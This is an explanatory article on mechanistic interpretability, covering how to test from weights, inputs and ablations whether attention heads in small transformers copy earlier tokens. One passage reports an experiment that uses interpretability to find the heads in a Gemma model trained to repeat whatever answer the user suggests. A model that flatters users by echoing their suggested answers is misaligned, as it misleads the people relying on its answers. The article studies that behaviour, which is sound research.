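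*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) treats the number of heads as a resource to measure. For induction, Sanford and colleagues' theorem implies that a one-layer model needs more heads as k grows, unless its width or precision grows instead. A two-layer model needs only one head in each layer, wherever the match is.

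## Can the weights show that a head copies?

Whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to depends on its OV circuit, which a researcher can compute from the weights without running the model. For each head, this circuit is a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number to summarize it. They considered several measures but were not sure that any fully captured copying.

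### Three measures

The head's OV circuit is the matrix M = W_U W_OV W_E, where M(b, a) is the change in the logit of token b when the head attends fully to token a.

The simplest measure is how many of M's diagonal entries are positive. M(a, a) is the effect of attending to token a on that token's own logit, so a copying head should have mostly positive entries on the diagonal, as the heads of the 2021 models did. But a positive entry doesn't always mean the token becomes more likely. If attending to "Obama" adds 2 to every logit, the diagonal entry is 2 but the probability of "Obama" doesn't change. Subtracting each column's mean first corrects for this.

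Another option is to count how many tokens raise their own logit more than any other logit, or how many have their own logit among the k they raise most. This compares entries within a column, so a uniform shift doesn't change the count. Setting k above 1 allows for variants of the same word, such as one with a capital letter or without a space.

Elhage and colleagues settled on a third measure, based on eigenvalues. Let v be a mixture of tokens, written as a list with one weight per token. It is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ if M v = λ v. When λ is positive, the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative weights, for example positive for plural words and negative for singular ones. Roughly speaking, if λ is positive, the words in each set make one another more likely and the words in the other set less likely.

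M has rank at most 64, so at most 64 of its eigenvalues are non-zero. The 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so they are quick to compute.

A head with random weights should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, because any W_O is as likely as its negative before training, and negating W_O flips the sign of every eigenvalue. Many eigenvalues are complex, because M is not symmetric. Elhage and colleagues confirmed that newly initialised heads behave this way. Many trained heads instead had mostly positive eigenvalues, which is the basis for the earlier count of 10 copying heads out of 12 in one model. Reading the largest entries by hand gave the same impression.

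The diagonal and the eigenvalues tend to agree because they have the same sum. The sum of the diagonal is called the trace. If M has a full set of eigenvectors, it equals V Λ V⁻¹, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors and Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal. Moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change the trace, so

trace(M) = trace(Λ V⁻¹ V) = trace(Λ)

If 50,000 tokens raise their own logits by 1 on average, the diagonal sums to 50,000, so the 64 non-zero eigenvalues must average about 780. But the diagonal entries and the eigenvalues can have the same sum without having the same fraction of positive values. A few large diagonal entries can make the trace positive even if most tokens lower their own logits.

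Later studies applied the top-k measure to larger models. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, classified a head as copying if at least 15% of the tokens they tested were at the top of their own list. In most of their models, "the top" meant first place, which a token would reach by chance about once in 50,000 tries. They then ran the models on short prompts and recorded which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the copying score from the weights correlated with this behaviour at 0.73. This is good evidence that the score reflects real behaviour, but a head can pass the 15% threshold and still fail to copy most of the vocabulary.

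### Matrices that mislead

Each of the following small examples gets a perfect score on at least one measure without being a good copying matrix.

| Example | Positive diagonal entries | Tokens that raise themselves most | Positive eigenvalues, excluding zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Four pronouns | 4 of 4 | none, all tie | 1 of 1 |
| Tokens on a circle | all | all | 2 of 2 |

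The two-token example is the matrix

[[−1, −5], [1, 4]]

Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0, so they are about 2.62 and 0.38, both positive. But the first column is (−1, 1), so attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 1. This reduces the first token's odds relative to the second by a factor of about 7.4.

This can happen because the eigenvectors, (−1.38, 1) and (−3.62, 1), point in nearly the same direction, about 20 degrees apart. The first token, (1, 0), is 0.447 times their difference. The matrix stretches one eigenvector and shrinks the other, so their second coordinates no longer cancel and the first coordinate of the result changes sign. Elhage and colleagues warned of such cases and described positive eigenvalues as evidence of "copying on average".

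In the pronoun example, attending to "he", "him", "she" or "her" adds 1 to the logits of both words of the same gender and subtracts 1 from the logits of the other two. The matrix of these effects has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which is 4. Every diagonal entry is positive, but attending to "he" raises the logit of "him" as much as that of "he". Elhage and colleagues often saw heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Whether this counts as copying depends on the definition, but such a head would not explain why a particular name reappears.

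The circle example passes all three tests. In it, 50,000 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle, and each token raises another's logit by the cosine of the angle between them. Every token raises its own logit by 1, more than it raises any other, and both non-zero eigenvalues are 25,000. But its nearest neighbours get almost exactly the same boost, and a third of the vocabulary gets at least half of it. Even if every boost were 10 times larger, a token would lead its neighbours by less than a ten-millionth of a logit. To detect that a head barely favours the token itself, one has to measure the size of the token's lead as well as its rank.

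### How well can 64 dimensions copy?

Perfect copying would require an OV circuit of rank 50,000, but a head's OV circuit has rank at most 64. Allowing a small amount of leakage to other tokens doesn't lower the required rank much. According to *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025), a matrix with ones on the diagonal still has full rank if no other entry exceeds one divided by the number of rows.

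For a head of rank 64, a short calculation gives the least possible leakage. Scale the OV circuit so that every token raises its own logit by 1, and let ε be the largest change to any other token's logit. For any matrix of rank r, the square of the trace is at most r times the sum of all squared entries. With n tokens, the trace is n and the squared entries add up to at most n + n(n − 1)ε². Therefore

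r ≥ n / (1 + ε²(n − 1))

which is the bound given in *Some upper and lower bounds on PSD-rank* (2014). For r = 64 and n = 50,000, ε must be at least 0.125. If a head raises each attended token by 8 logits, at least one source token must also change some other token's logit by 1 or more.

*On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (Malykhin, 2024) describes a construction that assigns each token a random list of +1s and −1s. Its largest error is at most 2√(ln n / r), or about 0.82 here. The diagonal entries are exactly 1, so every token raises itself most, and its lead over any other token is at least 18% of its own boost. A 64-dimensional head can therefore copy the whole vocabulary by the top-k measure, with a much larger lead than on the circle. Malykhin also proved that the errors can't be limited to a few pairs of tokens. If no error exceeds one third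 and the rank is proportional to the logarithm of n, a fixed share of all entries must have size at least of order 1/√r.

These limits help to show whether copying is one shared rule or a collection of memorised pairs. A head's W_V and W_O have about 98,000 weights, or two per token, which is too few to store a separate, detailed instruction for each token. The head can, however, apply the same linear map to every token's embedding, compressing it to 64 numbers and writing them back in a form that W_U maps to the same token. This rule is shared, but how well it works for each token depends on how well that token's embedding and unembedding match under the map. It may fail for a token whose vectors were never adjusted to match during training.

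A head in GPT-2 Small fits this description, although it lowers the logits of attended tokens instead of raising them. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that for 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the 10 that the head lowered most, and for 98.86% it was among the lowest 5%. Such wide coverage is hard to explain as a list of memorised pairs. But the calculation passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer, which may have helped to match them.

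The QK circuit of a one-layer copying head relies much more on memorised pairs, so the model in Quanta Magazine's example could not repeat "Gigamuru".

### The head also has to attend

A head with an ideal copying OV circuit might never copy an earlier token. If it always attended to the current token, it would only raise that token's logit, which changes the diagonal of the bigram table. Negative eigenvalues are just as ambiguous. In deeper models, Elhage and colleagues found heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token, and suggested that these heads delete information from the residual stream. If a head with the same OV circuit attended to earlier names instead, it would suppress their repetition.

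Reading only the QK circuit is no better. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searches for the training examples that promote induction heads. The search performed worse when it scored heads only by whether they attended to the right position than when it also used the value and output matrices.

The QK circuit is harder to summarize than the OV circuit because its scores are not comparable between current tokens. Suppose "Obama" scores 5 in one current token's row and 3 in another's, and the text contains 100 other tokens. If those tokens each score 4 in the first row and 0 in the second, "Obama" gets 2.6% of the attention in the first row and 16.7% in the second, despite its lower score there. One could subtract each row's average before comparing scores, but the relevant average depends on which tokens are in the text, so no correction based on the weights alone is right for every text.

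A head with a simple label can have a QK circuit that uses more than one kind of information. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights of heads in a deeper model into small components, and examines a previous-token head as it attends from "went" to "John". Some of the components that contributed most to this attention respond to names, and removing the main contributors suppressed the attention pattern. So this head seems to use the identity of the tokens as well as their positions.

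### Proving accuracy from the weights

For a simple enough task, analyzing both circuits together can yield a mathematical guarantee about a model's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer, one-head attention-only models to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

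The weights show that the head copies and that it attends more to larger numbers. Whatever the current token, each number's attention score is about 1.24 higher than that of the next smaller number, so it gets about 3.4 times as much attention. In the OV circuit, each number above about 6 raises its own logit more than any other logit, and diagonal entries are on average 21.7 higher than the others. The direct path and the position terms contribute very little.

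On the difficult list 63, 62, 62, 62, the head puts about 53% of its attention on 63 and 47% on the three 62s together. With the average OV values, 63 leads by only about 1.5 logits, despite the strong copying. A slightly flatter QK circuit would give the wrong answer with the same OV circuit.

The smallest numbers, which do not always raise their own logits most, are the right answer for only about 0.01% of lists, so learning to copy them would have reduced the training loss very little. This fits the earlier point that a shared copying map can fail on tokens it was not trained to copy.

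Running a model on all 16.8 million lists proves its accuracy, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues found a much shorter proof. As in the XOR argument, a single head's lead for the correct answer over a rival, multiplied by the softmax denominator, is a sum with one term per token. If order is ignored, the sum for a list with two different smaller numbers x and y is the average of the sums for the same list with x twice and with y twice. So if the model answers both of those correctly, it must also answer the mixed list correctly. The proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about their order. It took about 2^25 operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

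Even shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. One approach used about 2^21 operations and guaranteed 70.2%. Simplifying the matrices further lowered the guarantee to 61% in one version and to practically zero in others. The OV circuit was the main part the researchers could not simplify, so they had to multiply it out in full. They attribute this partly to not understanding how its weights copy 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions, although knowing that the diagonal is largest was enough to describe the head.

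Researchers have since used the approach on modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies having to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle to applying it to larger models. Applying it to language is also difficult because the 2024 proofs rely on a task with an exact right answer and on every list being equally likely.

### Can a language model read the weights?

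In 2026, researchers began giving the weights of small networks to large language models. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated an earlier study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly listed the copying heads of three small transformers. Kundu used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and trained three new character-level models, each with four layers of six heads, on Python code, romanised Japanese and English.

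Claude received only the middle layers, without the embedding and unembedding. It could do any calculation on the weights but could not run the model. Kundu then ran each model on random characters repeated twice and measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the position just after the earlier occurrence of the current token. Exactly one head per model scored at least 0.3. Claude named that head in all 15 runs, and every head it named had a higher score than every head it left out. It also named too many heads, listing four in each run for the Python model. Its mean F1 score across all runs, which accounts for both missed heads and false alarms, was 0.70.

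In this study "copying head" means induction head, so the result doesn't directly apply to a one-layer model. Claude looked for earlier heads whose output fed into the keys of later ones, and a single layer has no such connections. Claude also missed the strongest previous-token head in the Python model, which was in the third layer, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first.

Another of Kundu's experiments shows a risk of reading OV circuits alone. Claude was given pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, one trained to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. It computed how strongly each head's OV circuit copied answer labels such as "A" and "B". In all six runs, two for each of three pairs, it correctly identified the model trained to repeat suggestions. But the heads it named as responsible put only about 8% of their attention on the suggestion.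 When Claude could also see attention patterns, it named different heads, and all of them passed Kundu's test of attending much more to the suggestion in that model than in the other. An attention test cannot rule out that the first set of heads copies, and Kundu did not remove them to see whether they affected the answer.

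## Which test inputs separate copying from bigram statistics?

The weights show what a head would do if it attended to a given token. A researcher can test whether copying explains the model's actual predictions by running the model on texts where corpus bigrams, copying and induction would lead to different predictions.

The table lists four such tests. "Copying" here means that heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise those tokens' logits, as Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. Real models combine several mechanisms, so each column shows only what one of them would contribute.

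| Test | Change to the text | Corpus bigrams | Copying | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Replace an earlier token that does not follow an occurrence of the current token | No change | The new token gains if it is plausible | No change |
| Crossing | Add a plausible next token earlier on | No change | Large gain | No change |
| Crossing | Add an implausible next token earlier on | No change | Little or no gain | No change |
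| Crossing | Add an implausible next token directly after an earlier occurrence of the current token | No change | Little or no gain | Large gain |
| Shuffle | Reorder the earlier tokens | No change | Little change | Favours whichever token now follows the match |
| Random repeat | Repeat a block of random tokens | Same loss in both copies | Loss falls partway at most | Loss falls to nearly zero |

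### Swapping an earlier token

The texts "Obama spoke first. Then Barack" and "Jensen spoke first. Then Barack" both end in "Barack". If each word is one token, a bigram table gives the same logits for both, so in an attention-only model any difference must come from the heads. Induction can't explain a difference, because "Barack" has not occurred earlier in either text. A copying head makes "Obama" more likely as the next token in the first text and "Jensen" more likely in the second.

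If the swapped token came directly after an earlier "Barack", copying and induction would both favour the new name, so the swap would rule out only the bigram table.

A useful measure is the lead of "Obama" over "Jensen" in the first text minus the same lead in the second. Whatever the direct path contributes cancels out. For a single head in a one-layer model, leaving layer normalisation aside, the result is

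a_O m_O + a_J m_J + (a_J − a_O) r

where a_O and a_J are the attention weights on "Obama" and "Jensen" in their respective texts. Full attention to "Obama" favours "Obama" over "Jensen" by m_O logits, and full attention to "Jensen" favours "Jensen" over "Obama" by m_J. The last quantity, r, is how much the head would favour "Obama" if it attended only to the other tokens, in their usual proportions.

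The first two terms measure copying. The third appears because the swapped token takes attention away from the rest of the text, and this term can be mistaken for copying. If m_O and m_J are zero, r is −2, and "Obama" gets 70% of the attention while "Jensen" gets 10%, the measure is still 1.2 logits. The sign of r should vary between pairs of names, so averaging over many pairs will usually shrink this term.

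A swap can also change the prediction through a skip-trigram that copies nothing, as when an earlier "Israel" raises the logit of "nes" after "K". It is therefore better to check whether each new token raises its own logit than whether the output changes at all. This test does not identify the head responsible; identifying it requires replacing values inside the model.

### Crossing presence with plausibility

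The swap test can detect copying, but testing whether the QK circuit restricts copying to plausible places requires two current tokens, one that the candidate often follows and one that it almost never follows. For example, "Obama" is common after "Barack" and rare after "New". Pairing each current token with either an earlier "Obama" or an earlier unrelated name gives four texts.

Suppose the direct path gives "Obama" a logit of 6 after "Barack" and −2 after "New", and a head that attends fully to an earlier "Obama" adds 5 to that logit. An ungated head puts 30% of its attention on the earlier "Obama" in both cases. A gated head puts 60% on it when the current token is "Barack" and 4% when it is "New". The resulting logits of "Obama" are as follows.

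| Text | Bigrams alone | With ungated copying | With gated copying | With induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama arrived. Then Barack | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 6 |
| Merkel arrived. Then Barack | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Obama arrived. Then New | −2 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Merkel arrived. Then New | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |

The interaction is the effect of an earlier "Obama" after "Barack" minus its effect after "New". Bigram statistics make "Obama" a stronger prediction after "Barack" than after "New", by the same amount whether or not "Obama" appeared earlier. With ungated copying, an earlier "Obama" strengthens the prediction equally after both words. With gated copying, it strengthens the prediction more after "Barack", so the interaction is positive. Induction has no effect in any of the four texts because neither "Barack" nor "New" has occurred before.

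To test for induction, the experimenter can put "New" directly before the earlier "Obama", as in "New Obama posters arrived. Then New". An induction head raises the logit for "Obama" even though "Obama" rarely follows "New" in the training text. A gated copying head still adds almost nothing to that logit.

The analysis has to use logits, because probabilities create an interaction even where there is no gate. Adding 1.5 to a logit raises a 10% probability to 33% but a 0.001% probability only to 0.0045%. It also helps to subtract the average logit at each position, as Olsson and colleagues do when they score heads for copying.

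The final layer normalisation can cause a smaller error. If an earlier "Obama" makes the divisor 5% larger, the direct path's logits change from 6 to 5.7 and from −2 to −1.9, which produces an interaction of about −0.4 without any copying. An observed interaction of a few tenths of a logit is therefore weak evidence for or against copying.

Ordinary text sometimes contains equally informative cases, where the mechanisms predict different tokens. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on this passage during training in models with more than one layer. While induction heads were forming, the loss on "Potter" rose because the models now predicted "D", the first token of "Dursley". The loss fell on the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage. A copying head need not make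 the same mistake, since "the Potters" appears in the sentence just before. Olsson and colleagues offer the passage only as an illustration, but it shows that errors are worth collecting, because several mechanisms may predict a correctly repeated name, whereas a wrong "Dursley" after "Mrs" points towards induction.

### Shuffling the earlier text

A one-layer model without position information gives exactly the same logits after any reordering of the source tokens, as long as the current token stays last. With position information, the logits can change slightly, because some heads attend mainly to nearby tokens. It is therefore sensible to keep the token just before the current one in place too, which preserves patterns of three adjacent tokens.

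Shuffling should then have little effect on copying, because all the tokens it can copy are still there. Induction should switch to predicting whichever token now follows the earlier occurrence of the current token. Predictions from corpus bigrams should not change at all, so a shuffle that leaves the prediction intact does not distinguish copying from bigram statistics, but the swap and crossing tests can.

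*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) applied a version of this test to lists of nouns. The model read one list and then a second, which was either the same list, the same nouns in a different order, or a list of new nouns. The paper reports the surprisal of the second list as a percentage of the surprisal of the first. These are the medians for lists of ten arbitrary nouns:

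| Model | Same order | New order | New nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| Transformer trained on Wikitext-103 | 88% | 92% | 99% |

The control, in the last column, shows that having already read a list makes new nouns only slightly easier to predict, so the format of the text explains little of the improvement. In GPT-2, repeating the same nouns in a new order lowers surprisal by another 38 percentage points, and keeping their original order lowers it by 56 more. For the Wikitext-103 transformer, the corresponding reductions are 7 and 4 points.

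Simple copying may not account for all 38 points. A random reordering of ten nouns keeps an average of 0.9 pairs out of the original nine neighbouring pairs, so exact induction still predicts the right next noun about one time in ten. An experimenter can prevent this by using only shuffles that break every pair. GPT-2 also has enough layers for mechanisms more flexible than copying or induction.

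List length provides a second check. A model that uses which nouns are on the list but not their order can give each of n nouns a probability of about 1/n, so its loss is about ln n, which rises from 1.61 nats for five nouns to 2.30 for ten. A model that follows the order perfectly has a loss near zero at either length. Consistent with this, surprisal in the paper rose steadily with list length only for reordered lists, though it also rose slightly for repeated lists in the Wikitext-103 transformer.

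### Repeating random tokens

In real text, certain words tend to appear next to each other. A researcher can remove these regularities by generating a block of random tokens and repeating it. Suppose there are 256 possible tokens and each block contains 32 different ones in random order. The lowest possible loss in the second copy depends on how much of the context the model uses.

| What the model uses | Lowest average loss (nats) | Typical probability of the right token |
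|---|---|---|
| No context | ln 256 = 5.55 | 0.4% |
| Which tokens occurred in the block | ln 32 = 3.47 | 3.1% |
| Which of them have not yet come up again | ln(32!) / 32 = 2.55 | 7.8% |
| The token after the earlier match | near 0 | near 100% |

The third row matters because a loss slightly below 3.47 is easy to mistake for weak induction. A model could reach 2.55 by tracking which tokens have already reappeared, without using any information about their order. Even perfect induction does not reach zero loss, because the first token of the second copy follows a token that has not occurred before. If the loss on that token is between 3.47 and 5.55 nats, the average over 32 tokens is 0.11 to 0.17.

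The first copy serves as a bigram baseline. Every token in the second copy except the first has the same predecessor as in the first copy, so a bigram table gives it the same probability both times. Comparing the losses on the two copies is safer than comparing the second loss with ln 256, or about 5.55, which is the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 tokens. A model trained on language favours tokens that usually follow one another, so its loss on random text can be higher. For example, if it puts 90% of its probability evenly on 26 of the tokens and the rest evenly on the others, its loss is about 7.3. Copying can slightly exaggerate the fall in loss between copies, because during the first copy it raises the probability of earlier tokens, which never recur within that block.

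Accuracy can miss partial learning. A model that ranks the 32 tokens of the block above all others, but in random order, predicts the next token correctly only 3.1% of the time, but the average rank of the correct token improves from 128.5 to 16.5. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured both on repeated random blocks, usually of 50 tokens. During training, accuracy rose slightly later than the average rank improved, because accuracy counts a token only when it ranks first.

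### Why random text can hide copying

Copying based on plausibility should fail on repeated random tokens. Such sequences are therefore useful for defining induction heads, as Olsson and colleagues do, but failure on them is weak evidence against copying.

Suppose a head gives plausible earlier tokens an attention score 3 higher than its default token. One such token gets 95% of the attention when only the default competes with it. On random text, each of the 32 tokens might score 8 below the default. Together they then get about 1% of the attention, so the head adds almost nothing to any logit and appears inactive, even though the same weights copy well when the earlier tokens are plausible.

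Even without a gate, copying is weak because the attention weights must sum to one. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 32 tokens and adds 8 logits at full attention, each token gains only 0.25. At the start of the second copy, this lowers the loss from 5.55 to 5.33. Ten such heads together would lower it to 3.92. The level of 3.47 is therefore a lower limit on the loss for this kind of copying, and a model that copies well in ordinary text could stay far above it. Experiments with artificial sequences can test how close a one-layer model gets after training on repeating blocks.

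If a random-repeat test fails, the experimenter should follow up with plausible pairs. For instance, they could place several surnames in the text, end it with "Doctor", and check which surnames become more likely. If the surnames become more likely but random tokens do not, the head probably has a gate. Induction depends much less on the choice of tokens.

The random tokens should also be sampled only from common ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 contains many rare tokens whose embeddings barely changed during training, and a head may fail to copy these even if it copies common ones. The text should also begin with the start marker used in training. Olsson and colleagues left it out of their copying test by mistake, and warned that without it some heads that match earlier tokens on real text get unusually low scores on the test sequences.

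### Fixed distances

In a repeated block of 32 tokens, the correct next token is always 31 positions before the current one, so a head that attends exactly 31 positions back can get a perfect induction score without comparing any tokens. A model is unlikely to learn this fixed distance from ordinary text, but a one-layer model with position information could learn it from training on repeated blocks of one fixed length.

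Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a subtler version of the problem. In their sequences, an output token follows a trigger token, and the model must predict the same output when the trigger returns. A run of irrelevant tokens comes before each trigger. In training, the two runs in a sequence have the same length, which can vary between sequences, so if the second trigger is at position T, the answer is always at position (T + 1)/2.

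With four irrelevant tokens in each run, the first trigger is at position 5, the output at 6 and the second trigger at 11. The token to be predicted is at position 12, and half of 12 is 6, so the positional rule selects the output. With two irrelevant tokens in the first run and six in the second, the second trigger is still at position 11, but the output is at position 4. The positional rule then selects the irrelevant token at position 6, whereas induction still finds the output.

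Varying the lengths between training sequences makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. Kawata and colleagues measure variety by dividing each length's probability by the length, then dividing the largest result by the sum of the results. This ratio is 1 when there is only one length and about 0.14 when the lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common. They proved that training leads to induction when the ratio is below a threshold and to the shortcut when it is above, and that the threshold falls in inverse proportion to the number of different triggers. The proof covers a simplified form of training, with one large step for each weight matrix. It also uses a layer whose input already includes the previous token, so it does not show that an ordinary single layer can learn induction.

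An experimenter can test for a positional shortcut by inserting random numbers of filler tokens into the second copy of a block, so that no single distance leads to the right answer. If the loss stays low on the tokens that follow an earlier match, the model is probably not using such a shortcut.

### Copy-paste language models

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, used random repeats to compare ordinary transformers with models that have a separate component for copying. This component, the copy-paste head, sits at the output and assigns attention weights to earlier positions. The probability it gives a token is the total weight on the positions where that token occurs:

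p_copy(v) = Σ α(j) over positions j that contain v

The final prediction is a mixture, (1 − λ) p_vocab(v) + λ p_copy(v), where p_vocab is the usual output distribution and the model computes λ separately at each position. Attending to "Obama" raises only the copy probability of "Obama", whereas a 64-dimensional OV circuit unavoidably raises the scores of some other tokens too. The component can also perform induction, because the vectors it compares have passed through all the model's layers and so can contain information about preceding tokens.

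The largest models have 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers of 32 heads each. Godey and Artzi gave them L uniformly random tokens followed by the same L tokens, a total of T = 2L tokens. They measured the loss on the second half and the induction score of every ordinary attention head. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3. At T = 128, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01.

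| Measurement | Ordinary models | Copy-paste models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the second half | Rises as the repeat gets longer | Near zero at every length, with full or hybrid attention |
| Loss at T = 2,048, full attention | 13.8 nats (uniform guessing: 10.8) | Near zero |
| Induction heads at T = 128 | 13–15 | 4 |

The hybrid models alternate between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to recent tokens.

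A loss of 13.8 corresponds to a probability of about one in a million for the right token, whereas a uniform guess would give it one in 49,152. Guessing uniformly among only the 1,024 tokens that had occurred would give a loss of about 6.9. This ordinary model had trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens, so the repeated text was well within the length it was used to. Its failure therefore shows how badly a model with induction heads can do on random text, and the loss alone does not show that the model cannot copy.

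Godey and Artzi conclude that the copy-paste head takes over work that ordinary models spread across many attention heads. That seems likely, but their head count excludes the copy-paste head itself, so a lower count does not mean that the whole model does less induction. The induction score measures only attention, and a head can attend to the right token without raising that token's logit.

Most of the copy-paste head's benefit on ordinary text comes indirectly, through the training signal it sends to the rest of the model. In models with 135 million parameters, the head lowered the loss by 0.031 nats, but by only 0.008 when Godey and Artzi stopped that signal from reaching the rest of the model. The improvement disappeared in models that predict single bytes, which have only 257 possible outputs. They attribute this to a bottleneck they described in *Lost in Backpropagation*. When the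 vocabulary is large, the ordinary output matrix discards most of the training signal on its way back to the earlier layers.

### Baselines for ordinary text

Results on artificial inputs don't establish how much copying contributes to predictions on normal text, where words repeat for many reasons. According to Godey and Artzi, about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a training dataset of web text, also appear in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. Many of these are common words such as "the", which a bigram table can often predict from the current token alone.

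A simple measure is how much lower the loss is late in a text than early on. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the improvement grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 when induction heads formed. In a one-layer model, it stayed small. An improvement shows that context helps the model predict, but it doesn't show how the model uses that context.

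It is better to compare the model with n-gram baselines on exactly the same tokens. These baselines should use the same tokenizer and training text as the model:

- A corpus bigram table gives the loss without any context before the current token.
- A corpus trigram table adds the token just before it, which a head that attends to the previous position could supply.
- Mixing the bigram table with token frequencies in the present text gives the loss that crude copying could reach.
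- Mixing it with in-context bigrams gives a similar reference for induction.

The most useful positions are those where the next token has appeared earlier but never directly after the current token. Copying can predict the right token there, but exact induction cannot. To estimate the effect of the earlier appearance, one can match each of these positions with another that has the same current token and whose next token has a similar bigram probability but has not appeared before. If the model beats the bigram table by more on the repeated tokens, it is probably using the earlier text in some way.

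Passages can also differ in how much they repeat. Aoyama and colleagues varied this in training data by selecting natural text with different shares of passages that contain repeated bigrams, while keeping the batch size and context length fixed. Models trained on more repetitive text developed stronger induction heads, and none formed at the lowest share, 30%. Selecting test text in the same way prevents unusually repetitive passages from inflating the result.

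Matching does not control for topic, because an article that mentions "Obama" is more likely to mention him again for reasons unrelated to copying. The swap test helps here too, because replacing an earlier "Obama" with "president" keeps the text about politics but removes the token available to copy. If the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" falls sharply while the logits of other politicians' names barely change, copying is a better explanation than topic.

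## Which changes inside the model show what causes a prediction?

Swapping an earlier token can show that a prediction depends on it, but not which part of the model is responsible. To find out, a researcher has to examine the parts separately or change them one at a time. This is much easier with one layer than with many, because no head takes another head's output as input and, apart from the final layer normalisation, the logits are the sum of contributions from the direct path and each head.

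### Exact contributions from a single run

At position i, head h adds the following amount to the logit of token c:

(1/S) Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E)(c, t_j)

where S is the divisor of the final normalisation in that run. The direct path adds (1/S)(W_U W_E)(c, t_i). Apart from constant biases, these amounts add up to the logit exactly. Each term in the sum over j belongs to one source token, so a researcher can separate what the head adds by attending to the current token from what it adds by attending to earlier ones.

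This example uses the text "Obama spoke first. Then Barack" and a model with one head, with S set to 1 for simplicity. The table breaks down the lead of "Obama" over "Jensen" as the next token.

| Part | Attention | Effect at full attention | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | none | none | 3.0 |
| Head, from "Barack" | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Head, from "Obama" | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
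| Head, from all other tokens | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6.6 |

Copying accounts for 3.0 of the 6.6 logits. The 0.6 from "Barack" is bigram information that happens to be in the head.

The split describes this run but doesn't show what would happen without the earlier "Obama". If a word that draws no attention replaced it, the head would put 75% of its attention on "Barack", and the contribution from "Barack" would rise from 0.6 to 1.5. The lead would fall by 2.1 logits to 4.5. This net effect is smaller than the 3.0 logits the head copies from "Obama" because the presence of "Obama" also takes attention away from "Barack".

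### Removing the direct path

An experimenter can remove the direct path by subtracting its contribution from the logits. The attention heads must still receive the embeddings, which are their only input.

Removing the direct path subtracts the same values for every text that ends in the same token, so with the divisor held fixed, it cannot change the difference between two such texts. If an earlier "Obama" adds 2.1 to the lead in the intact model, it also adds 2.1 without the direct path. The removal shows how much the model's loss depends on the direct path, but not whether the model copies. It also leaves some bigram information in the heads.

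### Removing a head

The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero. In a one-layer model this deletes the head's term from the sum, so in the example the lead falls by 3.6. Copying accounts for 3.0 of that drop and bigram information for 0.6.

Many researchers object that zero is an arbitrary value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a part of a model, and lists alternatives such as the head's average output or its output on another text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference texts and a deviation that depends on the present text. Setting the output to zero removes both, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation.

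The result can depend heavily on the replacement. In the next table, "Jensen" would draw as much attention as "Obama" and boost the prediction of itself just as strongly. As above, the head contributes 1.5 in texts that mention neither name earlier.

| Replacement for the head's output | Head's contribution | Lead of "Obama" | Change | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 3.6 | 6.6 | 0 | +1 |
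| Average over texts ending in "Barack", half with an earlier "Obama" and half with neither name | 2.55 | 5.55 | −1.05 | +0.65 |
| Average over texts ending in "Barack" with neither name earlier | 1.5 | 4.5 | −2.1 | +0.3 |
| Zero | 0 | 3.0 | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| Output from "Jensen spoke first. Then Barack" | −2.4 | 0.6 | −6.0 | −1 |

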